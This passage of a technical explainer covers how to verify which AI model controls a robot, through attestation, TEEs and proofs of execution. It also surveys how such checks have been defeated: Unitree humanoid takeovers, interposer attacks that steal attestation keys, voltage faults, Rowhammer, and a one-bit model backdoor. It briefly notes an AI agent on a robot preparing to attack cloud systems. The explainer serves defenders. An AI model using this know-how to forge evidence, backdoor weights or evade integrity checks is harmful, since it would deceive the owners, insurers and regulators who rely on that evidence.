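EAT's device identifier must be unique worldwide and must never change. This lets the warehouse owner identify which of 40 robots failed. But when a household robot sends tokens, every company that receives them can recognise it again, and companies that compare records can link its visits or follow it to a second owner. Tokens may also include the robot's location. Even without an identifier, an attacker can use evidence that a robot runs old firmware to choose which weaknesses to try.

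Lundblade and colleagues suggest several ways to limit tracking. A device can use an identifier that changes when it is sold or reset to factory settings. It can also derive a separate identifier for each relying party by hashing its permanent one with that party's identity, so that two companies can't match their records by identifier. The passport arrangement also helps, because the verifier can leave the identifier out of the result the robot shows to others, though the verifier still learns which robot it checked.

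In Direct Anonymous Attestation, an issuer checks once that a TPM is genuine and gives it a secret credential that makes it a member of a group. The TPM can then prove that some member of the group signed a report, without revealing which one. A shop could confirm that a visiting robot has genuine hardware and an approved VLA without learning whose robot it is. The robot stays anonymous only if the group is large and the other claims in the report don't identify it. If only one robot in the city runs a particular VLA, its weights hash identifies it just as a serial number would.

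Anonymity also makes misuse harder to trace. If someone extracts the credential from one TPM, they can pose as an unnamed member of the group until the issuer learns which credential leaked and blocks it. An insurer investigating an accident has to know which robot was involved, so it can't use an anonymous report.

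## Linking the measured weights to what the robot does

Suppose the warehouse humanoid passes attestation at 6:00 and lifts a crate at 6:20. The signed report shows which VLA the inference program loaded when the robot started, but not whether the same weights were still in memory at 6:20 or produced the command that moved the arm. Between measurement and use, an interval engineers call the time-of-check gap, a memory fault can alter the weights, or other software can drive the arm while the correct weights are not being used.

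Hashing the VLA takes too long to repeat before each movement, and even constant hashing wouldn't show where a command came from. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from ordinary attestation as a snapshot. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library and swaps the weights or diverts the program, the evidence stays the same.

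### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence that particular code ran to completion and produced a particular output. On the humanoid, the code might be a small model that looks for people in the robot's path. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe four steps:

1. **Request.** The verifier sends a fresh challenge, which works like a nonce, and names the function that the device should run.
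2. **Monitored run.** The device runs the function. Its root of trust monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes.
3. **Proof.** If the function reaches its end, the root of trust signs the challenge, the function's code, its input settings and its output together.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the signed values with the ones it expected.

A program gets a proof only if it runs to completion. Malware can't attach a genuine proof to its own output, because the signature covers the output.

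Researchers developed the idea for ordinary software long before they applied it to AI models. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite Flicker, a 2008 system that used a TPM to help isolate small pieces of code, and APEX, a 2020 design for microcontrollers that needs extra hardware on the chip. The earlier system most relevant to robots may be PEARTS (2025), which produces proofs on small devices that must meet real-time deadlines.

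### When the model doesn't fit in the TEE

The simplest way to protect a run is to put the whole model in a TEE, but small chips lack the memory. TrustZone-M, Arm's TEE for microcontrollers, divides a chip into a Secure World, which holds keys and security checks, and a Normal World for everything else. The Secure World usually has only tens of kilobytes of working memory. On the board that Kiri and colleagues used, it had 64 KB, but their image classifier needed 76 KB.

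Designers often respond by keeping a few sensitive layers of the model in the Secure World and running the rest outside. The Secure World then also has to contain the program that runs those layers, and a bug in that program could expose the keys stored there. Each switch between the two worlds also takes time.

Splitting a model mainly keeps its weights secret, which is a different aim from verification. Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier TrustZone systems that protect all or part of a model. They judged that all four stop an attacker from reading the protected weights directly, but that none lets a verifier detect a forged result. A buyer told that a robot's model "runs partly in a TEE" therefore learns little about whether that model controls the robot.

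### VECODI's third environment

VECODI keeps the inference code out of the Secure World. It adds a third environment, called Shangri-La, which sits in the Normal World's memory and has more privileges than the other software there but fewer than the Secure World.

The Secure World creates this environment by changing which software can access a region of memory. Between runs, it locks the region so that the operating system can't read or alter the model. When an authorised request arrives, the Secure World turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch tasks. It then unlocks the region and starts the inference code. No other program can run until that code finishes and the Secure World has locked the region again. The inference code never gains access to the Secure World, so a bug in it can't expose the signing key.

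The signed proof covers the code, the model's identity, a counter that prevents replays, the input settings and the output. It leaves out the camera image, which may be private. The signed code includes the driver that reads the camera, which passes the image straight to the model. A verifier can therefore tell that the image came through the expected driver without seeing it. The proof doesn't cover the camera itself, so it would still be valid if the camera were faulty or someone held a photograph in front of it.

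Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board, which has a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. They encrypted the classifier's last three layers and left the others readable. The Secure World needed 1,523 lines of VECODI code, compared with 34,865 for a version that ran everything there, which made the trusted computing base 95.64% smaller by lines of code.

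That percentage covers only code in the Secure World. The reduction helps protect the chip's other secrets, but a verifier who needs to know that an output is correct still has to trust the large inference library, which runs outside the Secure World. According to the paper, a flaw in that library could make a result wrong, although the keys would stay safe.

One inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,160.93 without it, an increase of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues leave out of the overhead because their comparison system would have to sign its results too. For a robot maker whose current product signs nothing, the signing time is also overhead, and each proven answer takes about 1.39 seconds.

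A shared secret key would make signing faster, but the verifier would then hold the same key as the device and could forge proofs. The owner, the insurer and the regulator therefore couldn't all check the robot independently. Kiri and colleagues suggest that, with a shared key, the model's provider could do all the checking, but this wouldn't help anyone who suspects the provider.

VECODI also keeps interrupts off for the whole 1.16 seconds of an inference. Figure's smallest network issues 1,000 actuator commands a second, so a joint controller running VECODI would miss more than a thousand of them during one inference. A separate chip with no urgent work could run it, for instance to classify what is in a crate. Kiri and colleagues propose borrowing a method from ASAP, an earlier system that allows interrupts during a proven run, but they haven't built this. They also propose producing one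 proof for a batch of sensor readings, which would require fewer signatures, but the outputs would arrive only after the device had collected the whole batch, too late to help a robot balance.

The team tried only one attack of each type, including reading the protected memory, replaying an old request and exceeding the permitted number of inferences, and the board blocked them all. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, leakage through timing or power use, and attempts to stop the device from working. They also assume that the Secure World's code has no flaws and that the model's provider is honest. VECODI therefore suits an owner worried about malware, but is less useful to an insurer who suspects the owner of physically tampering with the device, or to a regulator who suspects the maker.

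### Spot checks on a larger model

A VLA with billions of parameters is tens of thousands of times larger than VECODI's classifier, too large for the 10 to 32 MB of secure memory on a typical Arm device. Running such a model in the TEE piece by piece is possible but slow. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so added 473% to the time per token (word fragment) for language models at 4 bits per weight, and 626% at 8 bits.

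AttestLLM lets the model run outside the TEE and tests a few of its layers at a time. Before delivery, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a watermark, a hidden pattern of bits that appears in its output when the layer receives certain secret inputs. While the model is running, a protected program copies randomly chosen layers into its own memory, feeds them the secret inputs and checks their outputs for the pattern. If a bit is wrong, the device blocks the model and resets.

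The team tested six language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm processor running Android. All the watermarked models passed, and all the models without the watermark failed. Checking a few layers after every 100 tokens added 9.3% to the time per token at 4 bits and 8.3% at 8 bits. The watermark barely affected the models' quality. At 4 bits, for example, it changed average accuracy on four standard tests by about 0.1%.

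A single spot check can easily miss a small change. If a model has L layers, an attacker alters t of them, and each check samples k, the chance that r checks all miss the change is

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table applies the formula to a Qwen model with 36 layers, of which each check samples 4. Zhang and colleagues calculated the row for four altered layers, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

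| Layers altered | Chance that one check misses the change | Chance that ten checks all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 36 | 0% | 0% |

Ten checks take 1,000 tokens. That may be fast enough for a chatbot, but a robot could make many movements before a check sampled an altered layer. Spot checks would limit how long a tampered VLA could control the humanoid, but they would not prevent its first wrong movement. They work best against someone who replaces the whole model, as an owner might to make the robot pick faster.

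Sampling also doesn't show that the layers being tested are the ones producing the output. An attacker could keep a genuine copy of the model for the checks and run something else. AttestLLM counters this by monitoring the running model's memory, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy and reports changes to that memory. The attacker who took full control of the Unitree humanoid's computer would break this assumption.

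AttestLLM builds on *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a system for much smaller networks. *DeepAttest* hid a device's fingerprint in roughly a tenth of a network's weights and used a TEE to check for it after every 100 images. The four image classifiers tested ranged from 1.3 to 277 MB. The checks increased running time by an average of 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a graphics processor, though the second figure comes from a simulation because no graphics processor with a TEE was available at the time. In case the operating system is corrupted, *DeepAttest* uses a trusted timer to start checks that the operating system can't suppress.

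Both teams designed their systems to protect a device maker's commercial interests by stopping buyers and resellers from running unapproved models. The result of a check stays on the device, which uses it to permit or block the model, so an insurer elsewhere would still need a signed report. Watermarks also complicate the manifest. DeepAttest gives each device its own fingerprint, so the hash of the weights differs from device to device. A laboratory that had tested one copy would need another way to recognise the copies on the rest of the fleet.

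### The planner in the data centre

The humanoid's planner runs on a server, where memory is plentiful and some graphics processors have TEEs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used such a server, with Intel's TDX protecting the main processor's side and an NVIDIA H100 as the graphics processor. For each answer, the system hashes the model, its tokenizer, the question and the answer, and adds the graphics processor's attestation. The server's hardware then signs the result. For a conversation, the signed report also includes a hash of the earlier questions and answers, since they influence the next answer.

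Llama-3.1-8B took 43.3 seconds to answer one question with a proof and 14.5 seconds without one. Almost all the extra time went into hashing the 15 GB model. Over a session of 50 questions, the system hashed the model only once, so the total time rose by only about 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds. A planner that serves robots all day could spread the hashing time over thousands of plans. Producing the signed evidence took about a second, which is acceptable before a new task such as "take the blue crate to bay 4" but far too long for a joint command.

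Like Schnabl and colleagues' system, PAL\*M can attest to a conversion. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B took 813 seconds with a proof and 774 seconds without one.

PAL\*M depends on the code inside the TEE behaving properly throughout. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam et al.) presents EVOLVE, a system that addresses the case where an attacker subverts that code after the snapshot. One of the paper's examples is a server that holds several models and answers with a cheaper one than the customer requested.

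EVOLVE changes the program when the developer compiles it. Nearly every instruction that writes to memory, and every jump whose destination isn't fixed in advance, now goes through a small monitor in the server's start-up firmware. The monitor keeps four flags:

- the requested model started;
- it finished;
- no code wrote anywhere it shouldn't have;
- no jump went to code outside the requested model.

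The hardware signs these flags together with the input, the output and the verifier's challenge. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1. If a different model on the same server had written the output, the flag for writes would be 0.

The team tested EVOLVE on decision trees and small neural networks of up to 29 MB. EVOLVE made requests take an average of 1.07 times as long for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks, which write to memory more often. The largest increase was 1.9 milliseconds, for a network with fewer than a million weights. This delay is already longer than the interval between commands from Figure's smallest network, which has 10 million parameters.

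EVOLVE can't yet cover a planner that runs on a graphics processor, because the monitor can't track what the graphics processor writes. EVOLVE also can't handle a program that needs an ordinary operating system. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks are correct, but their proof doesn't cover the whole monitor. They suggest combining EVOLVE with systems such as PAL\*M. For now, an owner can get evidence about a large planner only by trusting its code to behave as intended. Stronger evidence is available only for models too small to be the planner.

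A robot company might also want to prove that a safety check ran on each plan. Jin and colleagues built their system to prove this kind of claim, though they tested it on chat agents. They put the guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the attestation shows that a response passed through it. Running there made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, not counting the time for attestation. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

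The language model in Jin and colleagues' agent and the guardrail's content-safety model each ran on an outside service, so the attestation covers the program that called them but not their weights. The TEE also doesn't measure the agent, which might get around the guardrail if it could run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the developer's part to text prompts. They warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. The same warning would apply to a robot maker that proved it had run a judge such as PROTEA's, which misses some harmful plans.

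### How the approaches compare

The table sets the systems side by side. The delays come from different hardware and different tasks, so they show rough scale only.

| Where the model runs | Example | Largest model tested | Added delay | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly in a device's TEE, piece by piece | AttestLLM's comparison system | 15 billion parameters | 473% to 626% | The model ran in protected memory |
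| Wholly in a server's TEE, with its graphics processor | PAL\*M | 8 billion parameters | 13% over 50 questions | This model gave this answer, if the measured code behaved |
| Wholly in a server's TEE, with a monitor | EVOLVE | 29 MB | 7% for trees, 113% for neural networks, on average | The requested model ran, and nothing else wrote the output |
| Partly in the TEE | Earlier split systems for TrustZone | Varies | Grows with each switch between worlds | Usually nothing about the result, since the aim is secrecy |
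| Outside the Secure World, in a locked region | VECODI | 76 KB | 0.83 ms, plus 230 ms to sign | This code and model produced this output |
| Outside the TEE, with spot checks | AttestLLM | 15 billion parameters | 8% to 9% | The sampled layers carry the maker's watermark |

Only two of these approaches, AttestLLM and its comparison system, ran on an Arm device with models about the size of the humanoid's VLA. The comparison system took about six to seven times as long per token as an unprotected model. AttestLLM uses spot checks, and passing them shows little about any particular output.

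### Proofs that don't rely on a TEE

A mathematical check can replace some of the trusted hardware. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. To check whether A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r, compute A × (B × r) and compare the result with C × r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes about a billion multiplications by the standard method, and one check takes about three million. A wrong product could pass a single check by chance, but repeating the check with new random numbers soon makes that very unlikely.

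In DeepAttest, Chen and colleagues describe Slalom, a system in which an untrusted graphics processor does the multiplications and a TEE checks them and does the remaining steps. The design seems to suit a Jetson Thor, whose graphics processor has no TEE, but it adds a large delay because intermediate results have to travel back into the TEE throughout the computation.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no TEE. It lets a maker convince a regulator, without revealing the weights, that a certain model produced a certain output. This would suit a regulator who trusts neither the maker nor the chip's manufacturer. According to the PAL\*M paper by Chantasantitam and colleagues, researchers have produced such proofs for several kinds of model, including language models.

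The main obstacle is how long the proofs take. The same paper cites about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an image classifier, and the EVOLVE paper cites proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as training a simple statistical model. These figures are for training, not for producing a single output, but they suggest that proving every joint target within 5 milliseconds is a long way off. A proof prepared after an accident, covering only the few seconds that matter, could take much longer and still be useful, provided the robot had kept a trustworthy record of its inputs.

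### From the output to the arm

Even a perfect proof of the VLA's output doesn't cover the several steps between that output and the arm's movement. On many robots, ROS 2 carries messages from one program to the next. Its security layer can authenticate and encrypt them, but only after the sending program has handed them over. *Seeing is Not Believing* reports that, with the security layer switched on, an attacker who could run ordinary software on the robot's computer made a real Franka arm perform unauthorised actions while the operator's screen showed the normal task. The researchers told the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged the problem.

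A signature on the VLA's output would protect it in transit only if the next component checked the signature before acting. That check also takes time. Jin and colleagues needed about 5 milliseconds to verify one attestation, which is the entire interval between Figure's joint targets. The motor-control model would also need its own proof, because it combines the VLA's output with joint readings to produce new numbers.

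The motor drives come next. Each runs firmware that turns a command into electric current, and altered firmware could exceed the command or ignore it. A drive with its own root of trust can report which firmware it started, but this again shows its state at only one moment. Real-time proofs like those PEARTS produces might eventually help. VECODI was tested on a development board, AttestLLM on an Android system, and EVOLVE and PAL\*M on servers. None of these tests involved a motor.

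A remote operator can bypass the learned models. If a person with a headset and hand controls guides the humanoid through a difficult grasp, the VLA may be in memory with the correct hash but contribute nothing. This can be a sensible way to rescue a stuck robot, but it also lets a maker present human skill as the model's. None of the systems described here records whether a person or a model issued the command that a motor followed. To find out, a buyer would need signed records from the motor controllers that identify the source of each command.

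Some checks examine the robot's movement instead, with a supervisor or another robot comparing camera frames and joint readings with the assigned task. This data usually comes from the robot under inspection, so an attacker who controls its software can falsify it too. In the attack on the Franka arm, the verifier was assumed to have no independent sensor. A fixed camera on the warehouse wall, connected to the owner's network, could have shown what the arm was doing, but not which model was controlling it.

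## How these checks have been broken

Researchers have defeated checks like these without breaking SHA-256. Some took over a robot's operating system from across a room. Others attached cheap hardware to a server and read out the key that signs its reports. The access an attack needs determines who could use it. A hacker nearby can reach the robot only by radio, but its owner can also open it up and has plenty of time to work on it.

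### Takeovers by radio and over the network

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, the result of about three months' work on Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000. It includes a way to take over the robot through Bluetooth. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a second route to root access (full control of the operating system), which starts on a network that can reach the robot. Neither route needed special equipment. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) traces the Bluetooth route to a fault in Unitree's cloud service, which would give any logged-in user a G1's secret key without checking who owned the robot.

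According to Laflamme, an intruder could then swap the onboard AI models, plant backdoors in them, and turn off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kg. A hijacked G1 could also attack another within Bluetooth range, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any repaired version of the robot's own software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released one on 1 September, but that Laflamme had not tested it. The cloud repair stops strangers from getting the key, but an account registered to the robot can still get it. An owner who stays on the old firmware may therefore still be able to get root access, which is a problem for an insurer who suspects the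 owner.

In September 2025, before UniBLEed, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a similar takeover that used Bluetooth to attack two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid when it published *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre point out in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that every unit contained the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who learned the keys from one robot had them for all.

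*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes an AI agent that ran on a Unitree G1, mapped Unitree's cloud systems and prepared to attack them. If a maker runs its update or attestation service on the same cloud, one hijacked robot could endanger the checks on the whole fleet. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a way to take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also altered Unitree's software to unlock movements that the company had blocked, which a warehouse owner might also want to do.

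Restarting a robot doesn't necessarily remove an intruder. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes attacks on Unitree's Go2 robot dog that gave persistent access because a button on the hand controller could trigger them again. A restart forces the robot to take new measurements, but a boot record that stops at the kernel wouldn't cover a malicious program stored among the robot's actions.

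Remote attacks also make up most of the published record. In Modern Robotics & A.I., a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference analysed 1,134 known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could use 897 of them over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, only 127 had a confirmed fix. The count may understate physical attacks, because a vendor that considers them outside its responsibility may never register them as flaws.

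### What root access can and can't do to attestation

Neither The Hacker News nor Paganini describes a test of UniBLEed against attestation. If a robot had a TPM that measured its weights, the result would depend on when the attacker got in and what they changed.

An intruder can exploit the time-of-check gap by gaining root access after start-up through a flaw in a running program. They can then alter the VLA in memory or send their own commands to the arms, and the owner's server still passes the robot because its start-up measurements match.

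Replacing the weights file on the disk is riskier for the intruder, because the robot would record a different hash at the next start and the server would reject it. Linux's IMA might record the new file sooner, when the inference program opens it, but an intruder who controls the kernel can interfere with IMA.

With root access alone, an intruder cannot set the boot registers to chosen values or read the signing key out of a TPM chip. The intruder can block the report, but then the dispatch system should stop giving the robot work. The intruder might instead forward the server's nonce to a healthy robot and return that robot's report. This fails if the server stores a separate key for each robot, but can succeed if the server accepts a report from any genuine machine of that make.

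These limits hold only if software cannot exploit a flaw in the TPM or TEE itself. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several such flaws in server TEEs, including CacheWarp (2023), which it calls the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection in AMD's SEV-SNP. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra's developers have since patched the flaw. Vendors can usually fix flaws like these with an update, and a verifier can then reject machines that report the old version.

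### Reading a server's memory for less than $1,000

The cloud planner's TEE keeps its data in memory chips outside the processor, so the processor encrypts everything it sends to them. In 2025, two teams published three attacks on the connection between the processor and memory. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Their attacks exploited these processors' deterministic encryption, which means that the same data written to the same place always gives the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, which had stronger encryption but protected only 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect 1 TB.

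SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and the university KU Leuven give the costs of the two earlier attacks. The table also uses times from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company builds on TEEs.

| Attack | Protection attacked | Equipment | Reported time | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
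| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Less than €50 | Not given | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Less than $1,000 | Less than 45 minutes | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Less than $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Intel attestation keys, and other signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

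Sources disagree about how long TEE.fail takes. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives a time of three minutes and says the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which a dishonest server operator already does. Earlier work put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues bought their equipment second-hand.

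Chuang and colleagues broke these checks in ways a verifier would not have noticed. They took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. According to the essay, they then signed a report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also presented an NVIDIA graphics processor's attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language model's interface without any trusted execution environment (TEE) protection while the checks still passed.

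This directly weakens evidence about the humanoid's planner. PAL\*M, the system that proves which model gave an answer, relies on Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. A data-centre operator willing to attack its own server could forge the Intel part of that evidence. The guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested on Amazon's cloud has a different weakness. According to the essay, Amazon's Nitro has no encrypted memory of this kind, so its users depend on Amazon to keep intruders and dishonest staff away from the hardware.

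None of the vendors plans to fix these processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption by updating the processor's microcode. Both companies had issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the KU Leuven team, but Battering RAM works despite them.

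The attacks do not transfer directly to the robot's AI computer. A Jetson Thor's memory chips are soldered to the module, so an interposer made for a server's memory slot wouldn't fit. Thor's VLA also runs in memory that the main operating system can reach, so an intruder with root access could change it without an interposer.

### Why a stolen key is worse than a hijacked robot

If an intruder hijacks one of the warehouse's 40 robots, the other 39 can still send reliable reports. The hijacked robot's TPM also limits which false measurements it can report. But an intruder who extracts the signing key can use an ordinary laptop to sign any measurements they like, with the server's latest nonce. The signature is valid, so the server can't detect the fraud by examining the report.

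TEE.fail had a wider effect because Intel's processors hold a key that certifies other attestation keys. With that key from one processor, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and use them on any computer. A verifier that accepted any genuine Intel machine would also have accepted any number of fake ones.

The damage also depends on what passing the check unlocks. WireTap used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the network's secret seed. Similarly, a robot maker that releases the decryption key for its VLA after a successful attestation would give the key to anyone who could forge a report. Blocking the stolen attestation key afterwards would not remove the forger's copy of the weights.

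A certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. The researcher who found this tested it on two vacuums of their own. In 24 hours they also saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, about 674,000 of which gave a reply linked to the command feature. SharkNinja repaired its cloud service in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the fault. The certificate was not an attestation key, but the fleet had the same weakness in that a credential stolen from one machine worked against others.

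The warehouse owner can limit the damage by using a separate key for each robot. An attacker who steals robot 12's key can then imitate only robot 12, and a second report from robot 12 might reveal the theft.

### Voltage faults on chips closer to a robot's

A brief disturbance in a chip's power supply can make the chip miscalculate or skip a security check. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have used such faults to attack several chips that are more like a robot's than a server processor is.

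In 2021, Otto Bittner and colleagues defeated the start-up security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in the Jetson TX2 and an earlier Tesla driving computer. They ran code with the highest privileges and extracted keys that protect later start-up stages. On such a chip, an attacker could change the first program that takes measurements, and a remote verifier would receive whatever hashes the attacker chose.

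Two years later, another Berlin team published faulTPM, an attack on the firmware TPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. It required about $200 of equipment and two to three hours with the computer. The team extracted the chip's secret and used it to obtain everything the TPM had stored. AMD responded that physical attacks are typically outside the scope of a processor's security design. The team tested only AMD processors, so the same attack may not work on a Jetson. But the Jetson's firmware TPM also derives its identity from a secret in the chip's fuses, so it is worth asking NVIDIA how it protects that secret.

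Tesla's driving computer is closer to a robot, since it runs learned models in a machine its owner keeps at home. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob presented a voltage attack, using about €600 of equipment, that gave them root access to the computer. They could read its code and stored data, including the unique key that identifies it to Tesla's servers. If a robot signed its reports with a key like that, an owner who extracted the key could forge reports from then on, even after putting the robot back together.

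A separate TPM chip is harder to attack in this way, because its makers design it to resist faults and have laboratories test it. But its wires to the main processor may be easy to reach. In 2018, Jeremy Boone of the security company NCC Group published TPM Genie, a device that sits on those wires and can change measurements on their way to the chip. The TPM then signs the false measurements with its own key, which never leaves the chip. Start-up software can protect the messages against changes, so a buyer should ask both whether the chip has a certificate and whether the robot's software protects these messages.

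None of these experiments used a Jetson Orin or Thor. Newer chips often have extra defences against voltage faults, but the older results show that a fuse-based root of trust can fail when the device's owner is the attacker.

### Weights that change after the check

Some attacks change the weights in memory without touching the signing key or the stored files. Memory chips pack their cells so closely that repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in the next, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first demonstration of Rowhammer on NVIDIA graphics processors. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card, a single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

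One flipped bit can do so much damage because, in a common 16-bit format, it can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can swamp every other value in the calculation. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers have a fixed range, so a single flip does less. Even so, Adnan Rakin and colleagues calculated in 2019 that 13 well-chosen flips among 93 million bits would cut one such classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. The weights of the humanoid's 4-bit VLA would have similar protection, but compressed models usually keep some scaling factors in a 16-bit format.

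An owner would soon notice if a bit flip made a robot useless, but a flip that adds a backdoor is harder to spot. In OneFlip, published in 2025, researchers at George Mason University changed one bit in image classifiers so that a chosen trigger produced the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by well under one percentage point. Like a poisoned model, the altered model would probably pass an ordinary acceptance test, but in this case the file on the disk would still be genuine.

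An ordinary verifier wouldn't detect either kind of bit flip, because the robot measured the weights before they changed. Hashing the weights again in memory would detect the flip if it was still there and both hashes used the same data layout. Gan and Ghodsi's method of hashing on a graphics processor might make this practical while the robot is charging.

The attacker in these experiments has to run a program on the same machine as the model and usually needs to know the weights in detail. An intruder with root access on the humanoid doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can write to memory directly. The attack is more useful to someone with fewer privileges, such as another customer sharing the planner's graphics processor or the supplier of an add-on program for the robot.

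NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, this slowed models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The Toronto team found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an RTX 3080 and an A100, so the result varies with the type of memory. The team did not test LPDDR5X, the type Thor uses.

### Whether physical attacks should count

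Intel and AMD had warned before 2025 that their server TEEs don't fully protect against someone with physical access. They designed the chips for data centres, where such access is hard to get. The essay on TEEs gives the example of a Google data centre, which has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results, probably with several people knowing about it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that its real purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and that no layer of security has ever been unbreakable.

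Chuang and colleagues argue that many customers buy trusted execution environments (TEEs) because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine. Defenders of those products had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but a hobbyist can mount one for less than $1,000. According to the essay, chip makers supply isolated memory and signed measurements, but a valid attestation report does not show who has custody of the hardware or whether anyone has tampered with it.

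The industry is starting to fill that gap for servers. Some services now check that a TEE is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors in secure buildings. Intel has published a design in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The operator can also reset the processor's identity, which invalidates earlier statements. According to the essay, the tools for this design have not yet shipped.

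These repairs would help protect the planner, but they work poorly for a robot. The warehouse humanoid has no guarded room, and cleaners, temporary staff and repair technicians can all get close to it. A delivery robot spends hours alone on the street. The owner could sign a statement of custody, but this would not reassure an insurer who suspects the owner. Excluding physical attacks therefore leaves out the owner, one of the main people the evidence is supposed to guard against. VECODI, the system for proving a small model's output, also excludes physical attacks.

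The vendors' position is still reasonable for some robot owners. An attacker who needs three hours and a workbench for each machine can't easily take over a fleet, but an attack through a Bluetooth flaw can spread from robot to robot, so a warehouse owner worried about outside hackers should fix remote flaws first. If an insurer or regulator suspects the person holding the robot, they need the signing key to be in hardware that an independent laboratory has tested against physical attack, and a way to tell whether anyone has opened the case.

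## Testing the model from outside when the device offers no proof

Many older robots have no TPM, and the maker of a newer one can refuse to let outsiders request evidence from it. A buyer or inspector can then only give the robot inputs and compare its behavior with that of a reference copy (a trusted copy of the model that was tested). Most published methods were designed for language models that companies rent out over the internet, so they suit the warehouse humanoid's cloud planner better than the VLA in its torso.

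### A test with two kinds of error

The inspector can't require identical outputs, because language models usually choose words partly at random, and rounding differs between computers even when the randomness is off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off and put 100 questions to online services offering two open models. The answers never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models.

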